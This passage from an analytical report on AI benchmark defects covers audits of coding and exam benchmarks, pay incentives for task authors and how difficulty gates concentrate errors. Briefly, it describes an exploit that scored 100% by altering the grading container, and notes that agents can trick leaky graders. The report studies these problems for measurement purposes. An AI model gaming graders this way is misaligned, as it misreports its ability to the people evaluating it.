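| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or discarded | 480 of 731 (65.7%) |
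| VentureBeat, on Datacurve's audit | Wrong grades on attempts at 30 tasks | 8.5% for wrong work accepted, 24% for correct work rejected |

A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had audited the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The highest figure in the table, 65.7%, is the share of tasks that were edited, and many of those edits changed few results. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the files that control grading, often so that the grader ran only the relevant tests instead of a project's entire test suite.

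Results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 vary just as much. Working from the files, Wang and colleagues' auditor found major issues in 5 of the 89 tasks, whereas the benchmark's maintainers later repaired 28. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 only whether each task's tests were thorough enough, and it rated 15 tasks low. Gabor disagreed about two of them and lacked the expertise to judge three, but he agreed that the tests for the other ten were too weak.

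An audit's sample also determines which kinds of defect it can find. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 attempts from five benchmarks, all marked as failures by the graders. Such a sample can reveal correct work that the graders rejected, but not incorrect work that they accepted. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has a milder form of the same bias.

Auditors can also introduce errors. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) tested whether the 113 reference solutions in Datacurve's benchmark passed their graders. In the first run all 113 failed, because Kim's machine lacked software that every task needed. After Kim installed it, only four failed.

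### What the auditors had to gain

Datacurve published its figures for SWE-Bench Pro when it launched DeepSWE, a competing benchmark. Using the same method, it found that DeepSWE's graders accepted wrong work 0.3% of the time and rejected correct work 1.1% of the time. Datacurve designed the audit, selected the judge and sells DeepSWE, so it has obvious reasons to favor DeepSWE. It also describes SWE-Bench Pro as testing changes to single files, whereas Dan and colleagues say SWE-Bench Pro's reference solutions often span several.

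Kim's result is a reason for some caution about Datacurve's 1.1% figure. Four of DeepSWE's reference solutions failed repeatedly, even when Kim ran each one alone. The cause might be a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the software since release. The failures are consistent with Datacurve's figure, because a random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time. That chance is too high for a sample of 30 to establish that a benchmark is nearly free of defects.

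OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits, so it may be tempted to blame a test when its scores stop rising. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) reports that the SWE-Bench Pro audit came out in the same week as a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's findings also embarrassed the company. The first audit exposed faults in a set OpenAI had selected itself, and the second forced it to retract advice it had given less than five months earlier.

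People who build auditing tools also benefit from finding faults, because a tool looks more useful the more it finds. Gabor discloses a research fellowship at Fulcrum, whose auditing software he recommends. Four of the seven researchers behind Auto Benchmark Audit have positions at Together AI, a cloud company. The researchers released their tool and all its findings publicly, so others can check them.

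Scale AI had the opposite incentive, because it wanted its benchmark to stay in use. Its engineers had already revised hundreds of tasks before the last round, in which AI auditors flagged 200. The company repaired or discarded 157 of these. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is more believable because Scale, despite its incentive, found so much to fix.

The interests of those who report faults may also affect which faults are found. Terminal-Bench (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the repaired version, credits user reports for many of the fixes. A corrected edition by Z.ai, a model developer, contributed to 11 of the 28. A developer is more likely to investigate a task its model fails unfairly than one it passes unfairly, so developers' reports probably uncover more broken tasks than leaky ones.

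### Testing the labor explanation

Defects can arise even without task authors who are badly paid or short of time. SWE-bench Verified has defects, though its tasks were mined from existing software projects rather than written for the benchmark. OpenAI attributes the faults in both sets to this origin. Developers often settle what a change should do in long discussions, so the original report may leave out things that everyone involved came to know.

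The origin of the tasks does not clear the engineers who screened them in 2024, because hurried reviewers could have let faults through.

SWE-Bench Pro is a less clear case, because people did write its problem statements and lists of requirements. Dan and colleagues classify the 480 tasks they repaired or discarded by the main fault:

| Main fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grading setup or container decides the result regardless of the solution | 247 |
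| The tests require something the instruction does not state | 141 |
| The tests check too little | 34 |
| The instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 15 |
| Other | 21 |

In 178 tasks, or 37%, the main fault involved the instruction, which people wrote for the benchmark. Rushed writing could have caused some of these faults, but many also depend on the mined tests. In one task, the instruction is to use the name of an application's folder. Two agents followed it and reported "Sample.app", but the tests require "Sample" because the official fix removes the ending. A writer could overlook a detail like that even with plenty of time.

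Another explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that experts are the least likely people to state their assumptions, because they take essential context for granted. A Terminal-Bench 2.0 task about installing Windows 3.11 seems to be an example. It asks the agent to set up an emulator, a program that imitates an old computer, so that other software can control the keyboard. There are many ways to do this, but the tests accept only a connection through one file, which the instruction never names. That file presumably matched the task author's own setup.

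Buchanan and colleagues report a similar problem with computing resources. Contributors to Terminal-Bench 2.0 set each task's time and memory limits based on the resources they had used themselves, and some limits were too tight even for the reference solution. Overly tight limits and other environment problems affected 29% of the 28 repaired tasks. In 57% of the repaired tasks, the instruction did not match the tests.

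These examples make the explanation plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not compare experts' tasks with anyone else's. The explanation is also compatible with the labor explanation. An author can discover an unstated assumption by having someone else try the task, but somebody has to pay for that time. If experts naturally leave things out, poor working conditions could make it less likely that anyone notices.

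The third explanation is complexity. Wang and colleagues observe that major issues tend to be more common where the environment or the grading is elaborate. Their figures only partly support this. Math, where most answers are a single number, has the lowest rate of major issues. However, agentic benchmarks have a lower rate than science benchmarks, which have almost no environment faults because most hardly need an environment. Complexity may better explain which kinds of faults occur. In math, 65% of the major issues are in the instruction, whereas environment faults are more common in agentic and professional tasks.

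Some tasks were sound when their authors finished them but broke later. One Terminal-Bench task relies on an online protein database, and its reference solution broke when the database changed how it reports certain molecules. Buchanan and colleagues found this kind of drift in 12 of the 28 repaired tasks (43%), while the maintainers counted nine tasks with changed external dependencies in their announcement. Poor working conditions are an unlikely cause of this drift, although an author with more time might have stored a copy of the data inside the task.

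Task authors may have no control over faults in the software that runs and grades every task. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the graders ran inside a container that the agent could alter. One such design decision can make hundreds of tasks exploitable, however carefully their authors worked.

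### Comparing mined and authored benchmarks

If task authors' working conditions were the main cause of defects, we might expect authored benchmarks to have more defects than mined ones. The fairest available comparison uses Wang and colleagues' results from files alone, because the same auditor applied the same rules to every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Origin of the tasks | Major issues | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
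| SWE-bench Verified | Mined, then screened by engineers | 21 of 500 | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Mined, with instructions written by people | 85 of 731 | 11.6% |
| SWE-bench-Live | Mined continuously from new problem reports | 70 of 200 | 35.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Authored by contributors | 5 of 89 | 5.6% |
| GDPval | Authored by professionals | 80 of 220 | 36.4% |

Error rates range from about 5% to about 35% for both mined and authored benchmarks, so the source of the tasks seems to matter less than other factors. Screening may be one of those factors. Engineers had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, and Gabor reports that Terminal-Bench 2.0 received an average of three hours of human review per task. The kind of work probably matters too. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, requires documents that are harder to grade than code, and OpenAI relies on trained human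 reviewers to grade them.

All five rates could be well below the true ones. The auditor found 21 defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's engineers found 82, and 5 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the maintainers repaired 28. It seems to have missed many defects in both, but some of the 28 repaired tasks broke only after release, and the auditor could hardly have detected those by reading files.

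The pay arrangements for the two authored sets don't establish what caused the errors either. Terminal-Bench offered its contributors co-authorship instead of a fee, and almost a third of its tasks needed repair. Mercor paid its contractors, and the people who solved a sample of their APEX-Agents tasks found problems in only 10%. Unpaid work may not have caused this difference, because the two checks used different methods and Terminal-Bench 2.0 had been in public use for months before its repair, which gave many people the chance to find faults.

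None of these audits records what task authors earned, how many hours they spent on a task or how long they had worked on the project. When auditors report working time, it is the reviewers' time. At Scale AI, for instance, 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-Bench Pro, or about 18 hours each. The audits also do not break down defects by author, so readers cannot tell whether most of them come from a few people.

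## Pay per task, bounties and prizes

Since error audits don't record what task authors earned, the case against piece rates rests on an economic argument and on studies of other kinds of work. The argument has three premises:

1. A piece rate rewards an author for each task that a reviewer accepts.
2. Reviewers can count tasks easily, but finding out whether a task is sound takes hours of skilled work, so they miss some defects.
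3. An author who spends an hour checking one task could have spent it writing another.

If all of these are true, authors who want to earn as much as they can will check their tasks less than the benchmark's owner would like, even if they are honest and no more careless than most people.

Any of the premises can be false for a particular project. The owner may hold back part of the fee until the task has been used without problems, reviewers may catch nearly every error, or an author may have no other task to write. Many authors presumably also check their work out of pride or because they hope to get more work.

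### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) formalized this argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which studies jobs that combine several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. For example, in a factory where output is easy to count but quality is hard to measure, a piece rate may lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality.

Applied to a benchmark, the model has an author who divides effort between writing, w, and checking, k. The owner has a measure of the writing, such as the number of tasks, but none of the checking. The author earns

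pay = αx + β

where x is the measured output, α is the piece rate and β is a fixed wage. The effort costs the author C(w + k), which depends only on the total, so time spent on one duty makes further time on the other more costly. The model also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive and need a reason to go beyond it.

If α is positive, only writing raises the author's pay, so the author does no checking. If α is zero, neither duty pays better, and the author is willing to divide the time as the owner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the work is worth nothing without the unmeasured duty, the best contract of this form is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

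Checking is not essential in this strict sense, because an unchecked task may well be sound. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cover workers who put some effort into the unmeasured duty anyway. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best piece rate is then

α = V − sQ

where V is the value to the owner of slightly more writing, Q is the value of slightly more checking, and s is the amount of checking that the author gives up for each extra unit of writing. (In the model, s is a ratio of second derivatives of the author's cost function.) The best piece rate is therefore the value of the extra writing minus the value of the checking it displaces. It can be zero even when the owner badly wants more tasks.

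Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude from the model that an employer should put easy-to-measure duties into one person's job and hard-to-measure ones into another's. For a benchmark, this could mean paying writers by the task and separate checkers by the hour. They observe that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing, and that factories using them often monitor quality carefully.

### A worked example

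Suppose a benchmark's owner pays $600 for each accepted task and nothing for a rejected one. Each task takes six hours to build and has a 30% chance of containing a defect. One more hour of checking would cut that chance to 10%. Reviewers catch half of all defects and never reject a sound task. The author always has another task to write.

| | No extra check | One hour of checking |
|---|---|---|
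| Hours per task | 6 | 7 |
| Chance of a defect | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of acceptance | 85% | 95% |
| Expected pay per task | $510 | $570 |
| Expected pay per hour | $85 | $81 |
| Share of accepted tasks with a defect | 18% | 5% |

Skipping the check raises the task author's pay by about $4 an hour and more than triples the benchmark's defect rate.

If reviewers catch a share c of defects, the author earns 600(1 − 0.3c)/6 per hour without the check and 600(1 − 0.1c)/7 with it. The two are equal when c is 2/3, so the author earns more by checking only if reviewers catch more than two-thirds of defects.

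Both the owner and the author could be better off with the check. It reduces the owner's spending per sound task in the benchmark from about $729 to about $633, a saving of about $95, while the author would need only about $25 more per task to make up for the time it takes. But the owner can't see whether the author did the check, and simply raising the fee doesn't help. Doubling it to $1,200 doubles the author's hourly earnings with or without the check, so skipping it still pays better.

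A higher fee does encourage checking if tasks are scarce, because an author with only one task to write isn't giving up a second one by checking the first. The extra hour raises expected pay by $60 at a fee of $600 and by $120 at a fee of $1,200, so the check is worthwhile for anyone whose time is otherwise worth less than that increase.

The same arithmetic applies to prizes, such as the prize pool that contributors to the question set Humanity's Last Exam competed for. Suppose each sound entry has a 10% chance of winning $6,000, and judges disqualify any entry in which they find a defect. Expected pay is then the same as in the table, and so is the two-thirds threshold. Contest organizers can, however, examine a few winners much more closely than they could examine hundreds of accepted tasks. This protects the benchmark only if they leave out the entries they didn't examine.

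### Experiments on pay and quality

Much of the experimental evidence comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments there in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also believed their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them further. But a quota system, in which people are paid only after completing a set amount of work, produced better work at lower cost than an equivalent piece rate.

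Yin and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus for good work did not by itself affect quality or effort. But when people did two similar jobs in a row, quality and effort rose if the second job offered a larger bonus than the first and fell if it offered a smaller one.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses on a job that resembles checking a benchmark task. It asked 1,000 workers to proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 planted spelling mistakes, for a base payment of $0.50. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get an extra $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Another group got the extra $1 regardless of how many they found, and a third got no bonus.

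Workers offered the conditional bonus and workers who got the extra dollar regardless both found, on average, 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus. Both differences were only just statistically significant. The conditional bonus cost less because not everyone earned it.

The researchers suspected that workers were already trying to avoid rejection, so they promised half of the participants their base payment if they found at least one mistake. Among workers not offered a bonus, those with this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Ho and colleagues think the fear of rejection also explains why simply paying more helped here, since workers were unsure how much they had to do to get paid and took fewer chances when more money was at stake.

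This doesn't necessarily contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues allowed each worker to do the proofreading job only once, so nobody could skimp on one article to start the next. Their workers were roughly like an author with a single task to write, who has more reason to check it when the fee is higher. Contractors on a large benchmark can usually write as many tasks as they have time for, so the results of Mason and Watts probably apply better to them.

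In later experiments on four kinds of job, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses helped only on jobs where people who spent longer also did better. This probably limits what any pay scheme can achieve with task authors. More time will probably help an author find a missing file or a test that fails at random, but it may not help with an unstated assumption, which an author can miss on every rereading. If the extra hour in the worked example cut the chance of a defect only from 30% to 25%, checking would never pay, even if reviewers caught every defect.

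Studies of data labeling suggest a similar conclusion. In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of how researchers measure agreement between labelers, James (2026) concludes that a flat fee per item encourages speed over accuracy and can leave slow or careful workers with very low hourly earnings. Bonuses can improve accuracy, but their effect depends on how difficult the job is and whether the criteria are clear. James recommends fair hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes.

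### Windshields at Safelite

The best-known success of piece rates comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windows. In 1994 and 1995, new managers gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to pay per window, with a guaranteed minimum close to the old wage. Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996) estimated that output rose by 20% to 36%, depending on what the calculation held constant. In the published version (2000), he put the increase at 44% per worker and reported that profits also rose.

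More than half of the gain in the 1996 analysis came from the same people working faster. Some of the rest came from hiring and keeping more productive installers. This kind of selection could help or harm a benchmark, because a piece rate will attract authors who can write acceptable tasks quickly, and these may be the most skilled authors or the ones who check their work least.

Lazear suggested that firms that still pay by the hour may do so because it gives them better quality or lower monitoring costs. Safelite also had an unusual safeguard against shoddy work, which installers had to fix at their own expense, according to the economics website Living Economics.

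A rule like this works only as well as the owner can find the faults. Suppose the task authors in the worked example had to spend another six hours rebuilding a defective task instead of losing the fee. Checking would then be worth their time only if reviewers caught more than five-sixths of defects, a higher threshold than before. Safelite could probably find that share of faults easily, because drivers complain when a new windshield leaks, but an AI model that fails a broken task usually doesn't report the fault.

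### Paying per conversation or by the hour

The IBM study *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared piece rates with hourly pay on work much closer to writing benchmark tasks. Two groups wrote conversations for testing chatbots that answer questions from a collection of documents. They made up a series of questions, searched for relevant passages and corrected the chatbot's answers. Seven in-house writers earned an hourly wage, while forty at an outside company earned a fee for each accepted conversation and sometimes had to redo a poor one for no extra pay.

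The outside company's reviewers rejected 309 of its writers' 800 conversations. IBM's in-house writers then reviewed 251 of the remaining 491. They accepted 69% of these, compared with 87% of the conversations written in-house. If those 251 were typical, about 42% of the 800 would have passed both reviews.

At first sight, this is strong evidence against piece rates. But the two groups differed in other ways:

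- The in-house writers could message the researchers and get an immediate answer. The outside writers had to go through a representative of their company, who decided how to pass on any feedback.
- Five of the seven in-house writers had at least five years' experience of such work, while 16 of the 24 outside writers who answered a survey had less than three.
- The in-house writers did the reviewing, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have preferred their own group's conversations.

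The pilot gives some idea of how much these differences mattered:

| Average per conversation | Pilot, paid per conversation | Pilot, paid hourly | Main phase, paid per conversation | Main phase, paid hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns (a question and its answer) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers the writer corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

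In the pilot, both groups wrote short, easy conversations, and the researchers asked both for harder ones. The gap between the groups appeared only after that request. If the pay arrangements were the same in the pilot, they did not produce a gap by themselves. The in-house writers may have improved more because they discussed the feedback with the researchers in person. The piece rate may still have contributed, since harder conversations take longer and the outside writers would have had to do the extra work without extra pay.

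The reported working times also suggest that the outside writers worked at about the same pace as the in-house writers. They averaged 30 to 45 minutes per conversation, compared with 60 to 75 minutes for the in-house writers, whose conversations had almost twice as many turns. Dividing by the main phase's average number of turns gives about 7 to 11 minutes per turn for the outside writers and 8 to 10 for the in-house writers. The outside writers did use about a quarter fewer different passages per turn, so their work was somewhat thinner. The larger difference is that they stopped sooner, as one would expect when the fee is the same for four turns as for eight.

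### METR's task bounty

METR avoided this problem by paying more for longer tasks. Its bounty program offered $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, so a ten-hour task earned $3,000 regardless of how long the author took to write it. METR paid out more than $100,000 before it stopped accepting submissions in November 2024.

This scheme is weak because it relies on someone to report how long the task takes. METR usually required someone other than the author to try the task, and its *Quality Assurance* guide let the author and the tester split the bounty however they liked. The tester therefore had a financial interest in the task being accepted and in a long completion time. At $300 an hour, two extra recorded hours would add $600 to the bounty they shared.

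In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the pseudonymous contributor abstractapplic (2025) describes how this worked for one task in HCAST, a task suite that METR used to estimate time horizons. METR had paid people to attempt many of the tasks under supervision, but none of them completed this one. METR based its official length mainly on the time reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. The longer the reported time, the more both of them earned. The contributor reports being honest and trusts the tester, but is uneasy that METR had to rely on their honesty. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, which is almost certainly wrong.

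An overstated task length inflates the time horizon that METR calculates from the results. An agent that solves a six-hour task with an official length of ten hours will appear more capable than it is. The overstatement doesn't make the task broken or leaky, because it doesn't affect whether an agent passes.

The supervised attempts may have had the opposite bias. METR allowed people to give up on tasks where they were making no progress, mostly stopped them after eight hours, and averaged only the successful attempts. Slow attempts were therefore less likely to count. The tasks timed this way also tended to be easier than those whose lengths were estimated. If easy tasks appear shorter than they are and hard tasks appear longer, AI progress will look faster than it is.

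To find out how much the estimates mattered, abstractapplic reproduced METR's analysis and then dropped every task with an estimated length. The trend barely changed, and still pointed to AI systems completing month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 if the analysis included only models since GPT-4o. METR may have corrected the estimates well. The errors may also have been harmless because most of these tasks were so hard that no model solved them, and failing a task affects a model's result in much the same way whether the task's official length is 10 hours or 18. In that case, as abstractapplic points out, the errors could still affect results for later models that can solve some of these tasks.

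Two METR researchers replied to the post. Thomas Kwa wrote that good tasks are very expensive to create and that METR had spent more than $150,000 on timing people on its tasks, though he wished it had done this for every task. Megan Kinniment wrote that METR was more confident in an exponential trend than in the exact time horizons. Neither addressed the incentive to overstate hours. Their replies are a reasonable defense of the overall trend, but they don't show that the length given for any particular task is accurate.

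### Reused and AI-written tasks

Piece rates also give authors a reason to sell the same work twice. If an author can adapt an old task in an hour and sell it for another $600, that hour pays far more than an hour spent writing a new task. The benchmark's version is contaminated if the other version becomes public or enters a model's training data. A copy could reach training data directly through the contractor market, where the same experts write both benchmarks and training exercises.

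METR asked its authors not to post anything about their tasks on the public web but had little means of enforcing this. It labeled abstractapplic's task "fully private", but abstractapplic notes that METR could hardly have found out if the task's ideas had appeared elsewhere or someone had shared a solution, and adds that neither happened. METR also relaxed its testing requirement for tasks that had been used before, such as a homework assignment the author had once completed. This saves money, but other students may have had the same assignment and posted their answers.

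The only evidence of reuse is one contributor's explanation of how easy it would have been, and no case has been confirmed. In principle, comparing private and public tasks could show how much leaks matter, and abstractapplic tried this too. At first, using only fully private tasks delayed the forecast for month-long tasks to 2039. Kinniment suspected that the filter had removed all the shortest tasks, and once abstractapplic restored these, the delay shrank to about half a year, or two years for models since GPT-4o. Kwa warned that only 32 of the paper's 170 tasks were fully private, too few for a precise result. The comparison also can't detect secret reuse, because a task that its author had sold elsewhere would still count as private.

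Undisclosed use of AI could cause leaks in two ways. An author who pastes a draft into a chatbot may give the task and its solution to a company that trains on users' conversations. METR therefore told authors to turn off ChatGPT's chat history and to avoid other assistants unless they were sure the provider would not train on their data. If a model writes the task, it may also reproduce a problem from its training data, which it or a similar model could then solve from memory.

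The IBM study offers indirect evidence that authors might be able to submit AI-generated work undetected. Rosenthal and colleagues had an AI model generate conversations and sent a sample through the same review as the outside writers' work. The reviewers accepted 72% of the sample, slightly more than the 69% for the outside writers, whose work had already passed one check. A writer paid for each accepted conversation could therefore have submitted AI-generated ones with little extra risk of rejection, though the study contains no evidence that any of them did. The AI-generated conversations drew on a narrower range of passages, but a reviewer looking at one conversation at a time might not notice.

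AI assistance does not by itself make a task defective. Kwa mentions, for example, that Claude wrote many of the short tasks that METR used alongside HCAST. But METR's own staff developed those tasks and knew that Claude had written them, so they could take that into account.

### Paying for sound tasks

Some benchmark developers have tried to reward soundness directly. An early example is GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions. Its writers earned bonuses when other experts in their field answered a question correctly and when skilled people from other fields got it wrong. The bonus for wrong answers encouraged difficult questions, but a question with a mistake in its answer key would also have earned it. The bonus for experts' correct answers discouraged such mistakes, because experts were unlikely to give the answer in a mistaken key.

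A similar scheme for agent tasks would pay part of the fee only if an independent solve succeeds. Suppose the author in the worked example gets $400 on acceptance and another $200 if someone else can solve the task. Suppose also that the solver succeeds on every sound task and fails on every defective one. The author then earns $80 an hour with or without the extra check. If more than a third of the fee depends on the solve, the author earns more by checking.

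Real solvers are less reliable than this, and authors may demand a higher fee to cover the risk that a solver fails a sound task. The solver also needs to be financially independent of the author, unlike METR's testers, who could share in the author's payment.

Another option is a salary with a bonus that depends on passing a quality check. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this for people who were timed solving office tasks, not for the people who wrote the tasks. Everyone received a daily base salary. Among those whose work met the quality requirements, the top quarter each day earned 1.5 times the base and the next quarter 1.25 times. The ranking rewarded speed, but anyone whose work failed an expert's check had to revise it and got no points for that task.

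The results suggest that such a check can be fairly weak. When Zhou and colleagues later ran the benchmark's graders on the best human submission for each task, the submissions averaged 27.79 out of 100, and 29% scored zero. Either the experts had approved a lot of poor work or the graders were rejecting good work. Either way, someone who passed the check could not be confident of passing the grader, so a bonus based on one would have been a poor reward for success on the other.

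The simplest scheme is to pay for time. *MMVU* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3,000 questions about specialist videos, paid annotators by the hour to stop them from rushing. Writing a question took about 20 minutes on average, and checking it took another 4. Reviewers found that 83% of the first drafts needed no revision. They sent back or corrected 523 drafts and eventually discarded 72 of those.

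Hourly pay removes the reward for skipping a check, but also the reward for finishing. If people report their own hours, it creates the same temptation to exaggerate that METR's testers faced. MMVU's results don't show whether hourly pay is worth these drawbacks, because no group wrote the same kind of questions at a piece rate. Nine of the 67 annotators also co-wrote the paper and would probably have been careful under any pay scheme.

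## Accepting only tasks that AI models fail

Some benchmark developers use a difficulty gate, which means they accept a task only if current AI models fail it or mostly fail it. A benchmark can't measure how much better the next generation of models is if existing models can already do nearly all of its tasks when it comes out.

An unsolvable task always meets the requirement that AI models fail it. The requirement therefore removes only solvable tasks, which raises the share of unsolvable ones even when every author is honest and makes few mistakes.

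### How the gate concentrates defects

Suppose that a share d of the submitted tasks are unsolvable and that models fail a share f of the sound ones. The gate admits all the unsolvable tasks, but only (1 − d)f of the sound ones. The unsolvable share of the admitted tasks is then

d / (d + (1 − d)f)

For example, if authors submit 1,000 tasks and 5% are unsolvable, the result depends on how good the models are:

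| Sound tasks that models fail (f) | Sound tasks admitted | Unsolvable tasks admitted | Unsolvable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 5% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |

Task authors make the same 50 mistakes in every row. As models improve, fewer sound tasks get through, so the mistakes make up a larger share of the benchmark. Authors can raise f again by writing harder tasks, but these are probably also harder to specify and check, so d may rise too.

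The gate has the opposite effect on leaky tasks. If 50 of the submissions are leaky and models pass 90% of those, only five get through. This helps because reviewers easily overlook tests that check too little. But the gate removes only tasks whose leaks helped models pass during the trial runs. If an agent could trick a task's grader but none of the trial agents tried, the task stays in the benchmark and a later model can exploit it.

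A gate also weakens the main penalty for careless work under a piece rate, the loss of the fee when a task is rejected. Suppose models fail 20% of sound tasks (f = 20%) and reviewers catch half of the unsolvable ones. A sound task then has a 20% chance of earning its fee, and an unsolvable one has a 50% chance. To make the chances equal, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the unsolvable tasks, or 1 − f in general. Review would then also cancel out the gate's effect on the defect rate, returning it to its original 5%. If f falls to 10%, reviewers have to catch 90%.

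### A measurement on image labels

This effect is hard to measure on agent tasks, because doing so requires knowing which submissions were defective before the gate was applied. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured it on ImageNet, a collection of photos used to test whether image classifiers can name what is in a picture. Other researchers had already relabeled its 50,000 validation photos, so Guo could apply gates of varying strictness and count the wrong labels among the photos that got through.

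Overall, 11.1% of the photos had a wrong label. When the gate kept only the photos that one particular classifier got wrong, a quarter of all the photos got through, and 28% of these had a wrong label. When all 66 classifiers had to fail, 1,892 photos got through, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object, which are the hard photos a difficulty gate is supposed to find.

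The formula above overstates the effect here because it assumes that every defective item passes the filter. Guo's figures imply that all 66 classifiers disagreed with the label on only about a fifth of the mislabeled photos, since at least one classifier often gave the same wrong label. But all 66 disagreed with the label on fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled photos, so keeping only the photos that every classifier failed still produces a set with many labeling errors.

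Guo also found exceptions. The developers of ImageNet-A kept photos that a classifier got wrong and then had people pick out the clear ones. One annotator checked a sample of these and found wrong labels in 10%, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures that had fooled models, had fewer disputed answers than an ordinary set (10.5% against 19.2%), possibly because its developers had removed questions that annotators considered invalid. Human screening may therefore be able to undo the effect of accepting only items that models fail. But a person can usually judge a photo in seconds, whereas checking an agent task can take hours.

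### The rules of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, is the best-documented case of a benchmark that offered prize money and accepted only questions that AI models failed. The model only has to give an answer, which the grader compares with an answer key, so it is not an agent benchmark. Its closest equivalent to an unsolvable task is a question with a wrong answer in the key.

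The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI collected the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). They offered a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

Before submitting a question, the author had to test it on several leading models, and could not submit it if the models answered correctly. The rule was slightly looser for multiple-choice questions, to allow for lucky guesses. Reviewers with graduate degrees then rated the remaining questions, and the organizers and some reviewers made the final selection.

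The review rules did not require reviewers to fully verify an author's rationale (the worked explanation of the answer) if this would take more than five minutes. Reviewers were to focus on whether the question followed the guidelines. Checking a question that every model has failed will often take an expert longer than five minutes, so for many questions the author may have been the only person who checked the answer before the organizers accepted it.

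Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. With that much filtering, a low error rate among the attempts could become a high one among the accepted questions. If each attempt was a different question, and the models failed every question with a wrong answer key, an initial error rate of 3% would make 16% of the 13,000 wrong, and a rate of 5% would make 27% wrong. These estimates are rough, because authors could edit a question and try again, and the later reviews presumably removed some errors.

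### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, tested its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found some of the questions puzzling. It then checked the answers using both human review and AI analysis, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. FutureHouse estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions in these subjects, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

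One question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the one-hour limit in the official standard applies only to vials, and that staff should use an ampule immediately. A model that answers "immediately" gets no credit, which makes the question look difficult.

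FutureHouse argued that the need to defeat models had led authors to write trick questions that confused even the authors and reviewers. Another of its examples is the question of which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, but scientists have made only five atoms of it and predict that it would be a solid.

The organizers then had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported a disagreement rate of about 18%, along with 15.4% for the questions more broadly. When one dissenting expert was enough to mark a question as disputed, the 18% rose to 25%, just below FutureHouse's range of 25.3% to 32.7%. Much of the difference between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore seems to come from how many experts have to object.

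In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Alibaba approved 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. The 73% of questions that were revised or left unsettled weren't necessarily all wrong. Some revisions corrected only the author's rationale, which the grader never uses, and others fixed notation. An unsettled question may also be perfectly good.

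The models' scores before and after the revisions give a better estimate of how many questions had faulty wording or a faulty answer. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose by 29.9 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues revised, and by 7.8 points on all the text-only questions. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones must make up about 26% of the text-only questions. The same calculation for six other models gives 24% to 29%.

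| Audit | Questions | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answers that published research contradicts | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement | 18% |
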